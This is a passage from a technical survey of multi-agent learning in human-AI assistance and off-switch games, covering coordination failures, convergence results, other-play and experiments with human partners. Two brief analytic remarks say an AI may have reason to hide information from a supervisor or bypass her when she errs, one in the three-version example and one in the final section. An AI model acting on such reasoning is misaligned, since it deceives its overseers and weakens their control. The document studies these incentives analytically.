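| AI waits on both types | permit on 2.0 only | 1.75 |
| AI waits on modern only | permit on 2.0 only | 1.75 |
| AI waits on legacy only | permit on 1.0 only | 0.75 |
| AI never waits | anything | depends on ties |
| Human permits on 2.0 only | run legacy, wait on modern | 1.75 |
| Human permits on 1.0 only | wait on legacy, shut down or run on modern | 0.75 |
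| Human permits on both or on neither | several policies tie | depends on ties |

If the AI starts by always asking and the human adapts first, the agents reach the best pair of policies. If the AI starts by never asking, agents that keep their old policies when there is a tie may stay at 0.5 forever. If they break ties at random instead, they eventually leave 0.5, but they end at 1.75 only five times in nine and at 0.75 the other four.

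The table also applies to assistants that learn a best response to recorded human behaviour, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant. If the recordings come from people who are used to an AI that asks only about legacy code, the new AI will learn to ask only about legacy code.

### How bad the stopping point can be

Improving one agent's policy at a time stops at a person-by-person optimal joint policy. Sokota and colleagues point out that this policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one. A game that Garrido-Merchán uses shows why. Two agents earn 0 if both choose the safe action, K if both choose the bold one, and −P if they differ. Both choosing the safe action is an equilibrium for every positive P, however large K is. An agent does better by choosing the bold action only if its partner does so with a probability above P/(K + 2P), which is about 48% when K = 10 and P =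 100.

### How a partner's exploration hides the best action

Agents that learn by trial and error usually don't know the payoffs at first. They have to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed how this can lead a team away from its best joint action. They studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a little toward every new payoff:

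Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ (payoff − Q(a)),

where λ is the learning rate. In their penalty game, two agents with three actions each have two ways to earn 10 together and one way to earn 2. If they aim at different ways of earning 10, they receive a penalty k, and all other combinations earn 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, an action that might lead to 10 earns (10 + k)/3 on average, and the modest action earns 2/3. So the modest action looks better whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier found that the agents were almost certain to settle on 2.

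Their climbing game has become a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a new learning method, still uses it. Here are its payoffs, with the actions renamed:

| | Agent 2: high | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: high** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: low** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents do best when both choose high. But while agent 2 explores at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.3 from choosing high, −7.7 from middle and 3.7 from low. Low also looks best to agent 2, so both start by choosing low and earn 5.

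From there, the agents improve their joint payoff but reach only a local optimum. If agent 1 reliably chooses low, agent 2 can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to middle. Middle has the higher average payoff only once agent 1 explores less than 8% of the time, because it earns −30 whenever agent 1 tries high. Once agent 2 explores less than about 5% of the time, agent 1 also gains by moving to middle, for a payoff of 7. They stop there because high would now earn −30, and it becomes agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 moves from middle to high more than 77% of the time.

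Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that agents of this kind almost surely end up at an equilibrium, as long as they keep trying every action but explore less and less, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. The declining exploration that lets the agents settle also makes it less and less likely that both will try something better at the same time.

More information doesn't solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that see each other's actions and learn the whole payoff table. In the penalty game, two such agents can keep earning 2 even after both have learned that 10 is available. Each still chooses actions by their expected payoff against the partner's past actions, so they behave much like agents that ignore each other.

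### What gradient methods guarantee

Modern systems mostly learn by policy gradient. Each agent has a probability for each action and adjusts these probabilities in small steps, in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. If both agents' steps are small enough, their joint payoff rises, but they can still settle at a local maximum where the payoff is lower than under the best joint policy.

Suppose each agent in the File Deletion Game mixes between its policy in the 0.75 equilibrium and its policy in the team-optimal pair. The AI gains by moving toward its team-optimal policy only if the human uses hers more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). The human gains by moving toward hers only if the AI uses its own more than 2/7 of the time (about 29%). If both start by using their team-optimal policies 20% of the time, gradient learning takes them to the 0.75 equilibrium. If both start at 50%,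 it takes them to the team-optimal pair, which yields 1.75.

Much of the theory concerns Markov potential games. In these games, when one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, a single function called the potential rises exactly when that agent's payoff does. The simplest case is a team whose members all see the state, because their shared payoff is itself the potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents who each follow their own gradient converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when they estimate the gradient from a limited number of samples. The paper leaves open how good that equilibrium is compared with the best outcome.

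Later work mostly made the convergence faster. An ε-Nash equilibrium is one where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, find one in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if the agents know the gradient exactly. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, reduced the number of steps for that variant to the order of 1/ε, under some technical assumptions. Making ε ten times smaller then takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred. But the bad equilibria of the File Deletion Game are exact Nash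 equilibria, with ε equal to 0, so faster convergence may only get the agents to a bad one sooner.

Large simultaneous steps can be worse still. Suppose the human permits only on version 1.0, and the AI runs legacy code and waits on modern code. If both switch to their best responses at once, the human permits only on version 2.0 and the AI waits only on legacy code. Each has adapted to a policy the other has dropped, so both switch back. The payoff alternates between −0.75 and −0.25 forever, although never running code would earn 0. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) warns of such cycles and avoids them by having each agent move only part of the way to its best response.

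Another safeguard is to let the agents take turns changing their policies, as in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026), and accept a change only if it raises the shared payoff by at least a threshold η. Because the payoff is bounded, the process stops after a limited number of changes. This, too, guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than 2η by changing its policy alone.

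Agents can settle on a worse joint policy even when their interaction is limited. In an example from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. The agents affect each other only because an agent's chances of leaving one state depend on whether the other agent is there too. One choice is strictly better if both agents make it, but agents that start close enough to the other choice converge to that one. The agents keep visiting every state, so lack of experience isn't the reason.

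*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes two agents that each display a 0 or a 1. Together they earn 3 per round for matching on 0 and 10 for matching on 1, and they lose 5 for each agent that changes its number. Because each agent sees only its own number, there is a point where the ordinary gradient gives no direction for improving on matching zeros. The paper's remedy is to judge a change by its effect over k steps instead of one. This helps because the benefit of switching to 1 takes more than one round to outweigh the penalties for changing. If both agents switch to 1 for a single round and then go back, they earn 0 and then −7, instead of 3 and 3. If they stay at 1 for three rounds before going back, they earn 0 + 10 + 10 − 7 = 13 over four rounds, instead of 12.

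### Teams that share one policy

Engineers often train one policy and give every agent a copy, which leaves far fewer joint policies to search. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if interchangeable agents share a randomized policy and no small change to that shared policy helps, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. At this equilibrium, no single agent can gain by changing its own policy, even by a large amount.

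The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain by switching to another action. Let all the agents shift a tiny probability δ to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to δ, and the chance that two or more switch is proportional to δ². For small enough δ, the gain from one switch outweighs any loss from several. A small change could therefore have improved the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption.

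In one of the paper's examples, two taxis serve a group going home and a group going to work. They earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they both go to the same group. If they share a policy and can't tell themselves apart, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If an engineer then retrains one taxi while the other keeps tossing its coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the retrained taxi learns. Retraining both can raise it to 2.

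The coin-tossing pair is also usefully unstable, because as soon as one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does better by going to work. Emmons and colleagues generated random games with 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, and estimated that the best shared policy was unstable in this sense in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the size. They also found that restarting the search helps. A single run found the best known shared policy as little as 24% of the time, depending on the class of game, but the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

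A human and an AI aren't interchangeable, so they can't share a policy. The theorem still covers them, but in their case it shows only that a pair of randomized policies is an equilibrium if no small change can improve it. The 0.75 pair in the File Deletion Game is one such pair.

### Optimistic learners

A partner's mistakes can make a good action look bad, a problem researchers call relative overgeneralization. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, describe it as overfitting to the other agents' poor behaviour. One remedy is to give bad results less weight, and their agents learn only from evidence that an action did better than usual. This approach beat strong existing methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest.

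Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a mathematical basis. Instead of the average payoff E[r], an agent uses

(1/β) log E[ exp(βr) ],

where the average runs over what the agents might do. A larger β gives more weight to good results, and as β approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average. Applied to the climbing game with β = 0.2 and a partner who chooses at random, it reverses agent 1's ranking:

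| Agent 1's action | Ordinary average | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| high | −6.3 | **6.0** |
| middle | −7.7 | 2.6 |
| low | **3.7** | 4.3 |

Agent 2 also prefers high, so both agents choose it and earn 11. With β = 0.1, agent 1 would still prefer low. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on cooperative tasks, agents trained with their method coordinated more reliably than ordinary learners and earlier optimistic learners.

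Optimism about a partner can easily turn into optimism about the world, because an agent that sees only its payoffs can't tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Zhang and colleagues' theory applies optimism only to the agents' choices, and the rule that lets each agent learn from its own experience assumes that actions have predictable effects. In the version of the File Deletion Game where a crash is worth −50, running modern code without asking earns −22.5 on average. An AI that applied the formula with β = 0.2 to everything it doesn't know, including the human's version, would value doing so at about +1.5 and prefer it to shutting down. This is a good reason to remove the optimism before the agents finish learning, as Sinha and colleagues do.

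Optimism also fails when there are several good conventions. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that judged each action by the best result it could have. These agents did poorly in the penalty game with k = −10, because both ways of earning 10 looked equally good and the agents couldn't agree on one. Agents that also considered how likely the partner was to cooperate reached 10 every time. A mildly optimistic form of independent Q-learning solved four of Sokota and colleagues' six tiny card games, while the ordinary form solved three.

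### Letting one agent anticipate the other

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) changes what each agent takes into account about its partner. In the paper's test game, two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if they differ. Both start by choosing A 60% of the time. Independent learners and agents that take turns both settle on A, earning 5. A method that rewards randomness finds C from this start, but only at some settings.

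ACPO finds C from any start. During training, the agents decide in a fixed order, and agent 2's policy responds to agent 1's current action probabilities. Agent 1 can therefore evaluate a move to C by how agent 2 would respond, rather than by what agent 2 has been doing. They don't have to send messages, because agent 2 can calculate agent 1's probabilities from the state they both see. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best joint policy in games small enough to store as a table. On larger tasks with simulated warehouse robots, combat units and jointed bodies, it outperformed strong existing methods, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.

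The method requires each agent to have a copy of the earlier agents' policies, which an engineer can arrange for robots but not for a person. When the agents see only part of the state, they must also approximate the probabilities.

If one agent already knows a team-optimal pair, a simpler solution is for it to play its half and not adapt. The other agent's best response must then earn as much as the team-optimal pair, because the other half of that pair is available to it. In the climbing game, an agent that keeps choosing high earns −30 for a while if its partner is used to choosing middle, but the partner will learn to choose high too. In the File Deletion Game, a human who always permits on version 2.0 and never on version 1.0 leaves the AI with only one best response, which completes the team-optimal pair.

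### Learning an assistance game with a guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build their learning method for the repeated one-round game on this kind of stubbornness. They measure success over T rounds, each with a payoff between 0 and 1, by assistance regret. This is the gap between what the human and the assistant earn and a fraction α of what the best fixed policy pair would have earned on the same sequence of preferences θ_t:

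Regret = α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ (payoff actually received in round t),

where the sums run over the rounds and the maximum over all policy pairs. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average payoff per round approaches at least α times the best. A pair stuck in a bad equilibrium can have regret that grows in proportion to T, even though neither agent could do better alone.

Because the human runs a planner that proposes a policy pair for each round, and plays only her half of it, regret splits into two parts:

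Regret = (α · best − planned) + (planned − received).

"Planned" is the reward the proposed pairs would have received if the assistant had also played its half. The first part is the planner's own regret, which is all that would remain if a single controller chose for both agents. The second is a coordination loss, which arises because the assistant has to learn its half from experience.

The assistant runs a separate learning program for each action the human can take, so that it can adapt quickly when the planner changes its proposal. Each program chooses among the assistant's responses and updates on the resulting payoffs, so the assistant doesn't need to know the rules of the game.

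A rough calculation gives the T^(3/4) rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the planner's regret and its number of changes both grow like √T. In a million rounds it changes its proposal about 1,000 times, or once every 1,000 rounds. After each change, a good learner loses about √1,000, or 32, rounds' worth of payoff before it catches up. The total loss is about 32,000 rounds' worth, which is T^(3/4).

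The bound multiplies T^(3/4) by a factor that depends on the number of actions. With four actions each, this factor is 16, so even if the remaining constants are about 1, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first 65,000 rounds.

The rate improves to √T if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code. With four actions each, the assistant has 4⁴ = 256 possible policies, so the human can name any of them with four actions in a row. To announce that a message is coming, she uses an agreed random string of actions that she is very unlikely to produce by accident. For a million rounds, a string of 20 actions is enough to keep the chance of any false alarm below one in a million. Whenever the planner changes its proposal, she spends 24 rounds on the announcement and the message, and the assistant then switches at once. This is only slightly faster than the 32 rounds needed without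 the code, but the advantage grows with the number of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, a change takes 31 rounds with the code and about 100 without it.

Even if the human has only one possible action, the assistant may have to learn from noisy experience which of two responses is slightly better, and every learner loses at least on the order of √T on that problem in the worst case.

### Why 63% is the limit for fast algorithms

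The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP (RP = NP).

The proof uses games in which the human's action is only a signal. Suppose she has six equally likely preferences and two buttons, and the assistant has three tools:

- Tool X satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3.
- Tool Y satisfies preferences 4, 5 and 6.
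- Tool Z satisfies preferences 1, 2, 4 and 5.

With two buttons, the assistant can offer two tools. X and Y together satisfy all six preferences. But a planner who adds one tool at a time starts with Z, the best single tool, and can then satisfy only one more preference, for a total of five. This is also a person-by-person optimum if she presses the button for Z whenever Z satisfies her preference or neither tool does. For example, if the assistant offers Z and Y, neither tool satisfies preference 3, so she can't gain by pressing different buttons, and the assistant can't gain by changing what either button does.

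Choosing k tools to satisfy as many preferences as possible is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish a case where some k sets cover everything from one where no k sets cover noticeably more than 63%. Suppose a fast learning algorithm could guarantee more than 63% of the best payoff. One could turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, run the algorithm on random preferences and calculate the expected payoff of each policy pair it tries. If full coverage is possible, the algorithm has a fair chance of finding a pair that scores well above 63%. In the other case, no such pair exists, so the test never gives a false "yes". The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

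Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case. The percentage also depends on measuring payoffs from 0 upwards, so it can't be applied directly to the File Deletion Game, where payoffs can be negative.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the agents do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning can fail permanently if the preferences can react to past play. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for guessing the preference correctly. In hindsight, the best fixed pair of policies guesses correctly in at least two-thirds of rounds. But the two agents choose their policies independently, so in every round there is some preference they get right with probability at most one-half, and an adversary can always pick that one. The agents then fall short of the best fixed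 pair by an average of at least one-sixth per round, however long they play.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether the agents can reach the √T rate without agreeing on a code. Their guarantee also doesn't yet cover longer interactions in which the preference stays the same, or games in which the assistant has private information too, such as the File Deletion Game.

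## Working with a partner one did not train with

The File Deletion Game has only one team-optimal pair of policies, so a human and an AI who each work it out correctly will do well together even if they have never met. Many games have several team-optimal pairs, though, and two agents can fail if each plays its part of a different pair. Better training doesn't prevent this, since each agent's policy already belongs to an optimal pair.

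Suppose we add a green lamp and an amber lamp to the File Deletion Game. The human must light exactly one of them before the AI does anything, so she can use the colour to tell the AI which version she has. If both know the code, the AI runs only code that works and the pair earns 2, the most that anyone could earn. Two codes are equally good, and these are the payoffs when each agent follows one of them:

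| | AI: green means 1.0 | AI: green means 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: green means 1.0** | 2 | −1.5 |
| **Human: green means 2.0** | −1.5 | 2 |

When the codes differ, the AI runs modern code on version 1.0 and legacy code on version 2.0, for an average of (−5 − 1)/4 = −1.5. The pair would do better if the AI never ran anything.

The meaning of waiting can also be arbitrary. The off-switch game built from a path of three vertices has two team-optimal pairs of policies, each worth 2. In one, the AI waits only on vertex 2 and the human permits on vertices 1 and 3. In the other, the AI waits on 1 and 3 and the human permits on 2. An AI from the first pair and a human from the second lose 9 on average, and the reverse pairing loses 18.

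A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only if both agents make it. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with a new partner without any practice together.

### Self-play and cross-play

To detect clashing conventions, researchers train several pairs separately and then exchange partners. If π and π′ are policy pairs from two training runs, their cross-play score is

½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ].

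The self-play score is J(π₁, π₂). In the game with lamps, every successful run scores 2 in self-play. If each run converges to one of the codes at random, the average score with a partner from another run is 0.25.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players score up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards in order, one for each colour. A player can use a turn to hint which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Twelve pairs trained with a leading method of the time averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

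Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem with people in 2019, using the cooperative cooking video game Overcooked. They built a model of a human player from observed behaviour and trained an agent as an approximate best response to it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) cites that work as evidence that training against a human model improves coordination with people.

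### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to need no data about the partner. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave all probabilities and payoffs unchanged. Swapping the two lamp colours is a symmetry, but swapping versions 1.0 and 2.0 isn't, because their payoffs differ.

Other-play looks for the policy pair with the highest average payoff when one agent's labels are scrambled:

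J_OP(π₁, π₂) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. Either lamp code scores ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1.5) = 0.25. If the pair ignores the lamps and plays the File Deletion Game's team-optimal policies, it scores 1.75 however we label the colours, so other-play chooses those policies. The agents give up 0.25 with their training partners and gain an average of 1.5 with partners from other runs.

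In practice, the training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours. They also tested a version of the standard method that trains agents to predict whether each card is ready to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
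| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but weren't experts. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games, compared with 15.75 points and 45% of games with the other-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. So a high cross-play score between nearly identical runs is weak evidence that an agent will work well with people.

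A high cross-play score between training seeds might be weak evidence that the agent will work with another engineer's program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by writing 22 versions of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai, with different networks and training settings, and training each version eight times. They discarded the 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. The others averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, which is no meaningful gap. But the test covers only one game, and one team wrote all the versions, so it doesn't show what happens when engineers interpret a published method differently.

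### When relabelling isn't enough

Other-play can fail when several policy pairs still work under every relabelling. Suppose the human in the lamp game may also leave both lamps off. "Any light means 2.0" works whichever lamp she lights, and so does "any light means 1.0". Both codes earn 2 under other-play, but an agent that learned one will earn −1.5 with a partner that learned the other.

Treutlein and colleagues show that this is a general flaw. Hu and colleagues had proved that other-play is optimal by assuming that only one policy pair maximizes the other-play score. Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for choosing among tied pairs, and prove that the repaired method is optimal when agents can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. They are still dissatisfied because the tie-breaking rule is itself an arbitrary convention. They suggest redefining the problem so that designers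 may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

Ties may also explain why other-play still left a gap of more than 8 points in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues found an other-play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours can't remove. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with bots that imitate human play. The paper's method trains an agent as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed reference policy, so the agent can't learn to interpret them by a private convention. Agents trained this way had much closer self-play and cross-play scores, and they scored higher than other-play agents when paired with the imitation bots.

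Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with a larger entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably during training. In the paper's example, two agents earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and B each average 1/3, while C earns 1 with any partner. A large bonus keeps both agents close to random, so both come to prefer C.

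Forkel and colleagues prove that in every Dec-POMDP, gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from any starting point if the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting randomly, is above some threshold. The proof assumes that agents store a separate probability for every action and history and follow the gradient exactly. After training, the designer can remove the randomness by having each agent take its most probable action. In Hanabi, a standard learning method with a large entropy bonus achieved better cross-play than all earlier specialized methods. But the policy that every run reaches can be a bad one. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree led to extremely poor play.

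Some games have no safe option like C. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. When the colours and positions are scrambled, nothing distinguishes one card from another, and other-play agents succeed no more often than chance, even with their own training partners. A larger entropy bonus didn't help with new partners either.

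Two people could solve this by watching each other's eyes. Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, extends other-play with a similar cue. Each agent receives a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's network weights most heavily, and training pushes both agents to attend to the same objects. Agents trained this way picked the same card 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. In a version of Overcooked where only one agent knows the recipe, the average cross-play scores were 104 for ordinary training, 117 for other-play, 125 for the large entropy bonus and 132 for MATE. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners, and a person could not provide such a map without something like a camera to track her gaze.

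### A human who ignores what waiting implies

Garber and colleagues also study a human who doesn't infer anything from the AI's waiting. She permits the action if

E[ u_a(s) − u_o(s) | o_H ] > 0,

an average over all the states that fit her own observation, including states in which the AI would never have asked her. Garber and colleagues call her A-unaware, where A is the AI.

Her policy is easy to compute because it takes one average for each thing she might observe and doesn't depend on the AI's policy. With her policy fixed, we can find the AI's best response one observation at a time, as in the File Deletion Game. If each agent has 60 possible observations, a computer only has to go through a table of 3,600 combinations a few times. Finding a team-optimal pair is hard because each agent's best choice depends on the other's whole policy, but here only the AI's policy depends on hers.

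Better information can hurt this human. In terms of deleting files, Garber and colleagues' example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Version 2** | +2 | −3 | −½ |
| **Version 3** | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose first that she can tell only whether she has version 3. If she has another version, the code is worth (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = ¼ on average, so she permits it. The AI's best response is to wait on type A and shut itself down on type B. Type A code then runs on versions 1 and 2, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = ½.

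Now suppose she learns her exact version. On version 2 the average is −½, so she starts to refuse. The AI's best response is then to wait on both types, because she will permit the code only on version 1, where both types work. The expected payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = ⅓.

She refuses on version 2 because type B code would lose 3 there, although the AI could have protected her from type B by shutting down. A team-optimal pair earns ½ with either kind of information, so the extra detail does harm only because she ignores the AI's policy. An AI that can choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to hide her exact version. Giving the AI more information can't lower the payoff in this model, because the AI can treat a human with a fixed policy as part of its environment and ignore any information it doesn't need.

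Emmons and colleagues define a similar human for longer games. She takes her observations at face value, as if the AI never interfered with them. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, she assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't wonder whether the AI set the reading to send her a message.

### Assistants trained on models of people

A designer can also estimate the human's policy from data. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for AssistanceZero, their Minecraft assistant. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, and compared eight ways of simulating a builder for the assistant to train with. Three of them show the main differences:

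| Simulated builder | Error in predicting real players' actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the payoff | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The payoff maximizer builds much faster than people and predicts their actions badly. The pure imitator predicts people's actions best but builds too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the third model, which also produced assistants that worked well with the other simulated builders.

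They then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others.

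The simulated builders came from only five people, so it is encouraging that the assistant also helped 16 others. But each participant built only one house with it, which is too little to show how people would change their behaviour with longer use.

A robot can also use a language model to predict what people will do. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a person and a robot build one structure together, each with a private view of the target. A language model predicts what the person would do under each view she might have. The robot compares these predictions with what she has done and updates its beliefs about her view.

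Five people worked with this robot, with a version that skipped the predictions, and with a robot trained through self-play. All five finished the task with both language-model robots, in an average of 5.2 steps with the predictions and 6.4 without. Only one finished with the self-play robot, and the other four gave up in frustration. Their average trust score was 69 before the experiment, 85 after working with the robot that used predictions, and 57 after working with the self-play robot.

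Most participants in the pilot abandoned the self-play robot, but a designer choosing by self-play score would have picked it. In simulation, two self-play robots working together finished every time, in 5 steps on average, while two language-model robots finished 60% of the time and took 12. A self-play robot paired with a language-model robot never finished. With only five participants, the pilot can't give precise estimates. Because only the language-model robots had a module for conversation, the results also don't show how much of their advantage with participants came from talking.

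### Planning for an ideal partner or an actual one

A designer can give the AI its half of a team-optimal pair of policies, or a best response to how people already behave. The case for a best response is strongest when the conventions are arbitrary. If a user already lights the green lamp for version 1.0, an AI that uses the opposite code gets −1.5 instead of 2, and she would gain nothing by learning its code. In a large game like Minecraft, nobody can compute the team-optimal pair anyway.

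But a best response can also preserve a partner's bad habit. In the example with three versions, the unaware human refuses on version 2, and the AI's best response is to ask about everything. Refusing is then her best response too, so she has no reason to change, and the payoff stays at ⅓. If the AI instead plays its half of the team-optimal pair and asks only about type A, the payoff is just ⅙ at first, but it rises to ½ once she notices that every request concerns type A and starts to permit on version 2. Over a fixed number of games, this gives a higher total payoff than the best response if she notices before half of them are over.

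The AI's best response to a supervisor who makes mistakes may also involve bypassing her or hiding information from her. If the designer's model of her is wrong, the AI can bypass her even when her judgment is good.

When the partner is another designer's AI, a best response to existing agents can be the wrong aim. Hu and colleagues imagine ten levers, nine worth 1 and one worth 0.9, which give a reward only if both agents pull the same one. Separately trained self-play agents each settle on one of the nine, so a best response to a randomly chosen agent gets about 0.11 on average. If both designers use other-play, their agents both pull the lever worth 0.9 and get that reward. Designers can agree to train their agents this way, but they can't retrain members of the public who act as partners.

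With a human partner, it makes sense to check first how much a better pair of policies could add. The designer computes the unaware human's policy, the AI's best response and their expected payoff, then compares that payoff with what someone who saw everything could earn. In the File Deletion Game the two payoffs are 1.75 and 2, so no other pair could add more than 0.25. In fact none adds anything, because the unaware human already plays her half of the team-optimal pair. In the example with three versions, the payoffs are ⅓ and ⅔. That gap is large enough to justify looking for a better pair, and to play the one worth ½, she needs to learn only that the AI never asks about type B code.
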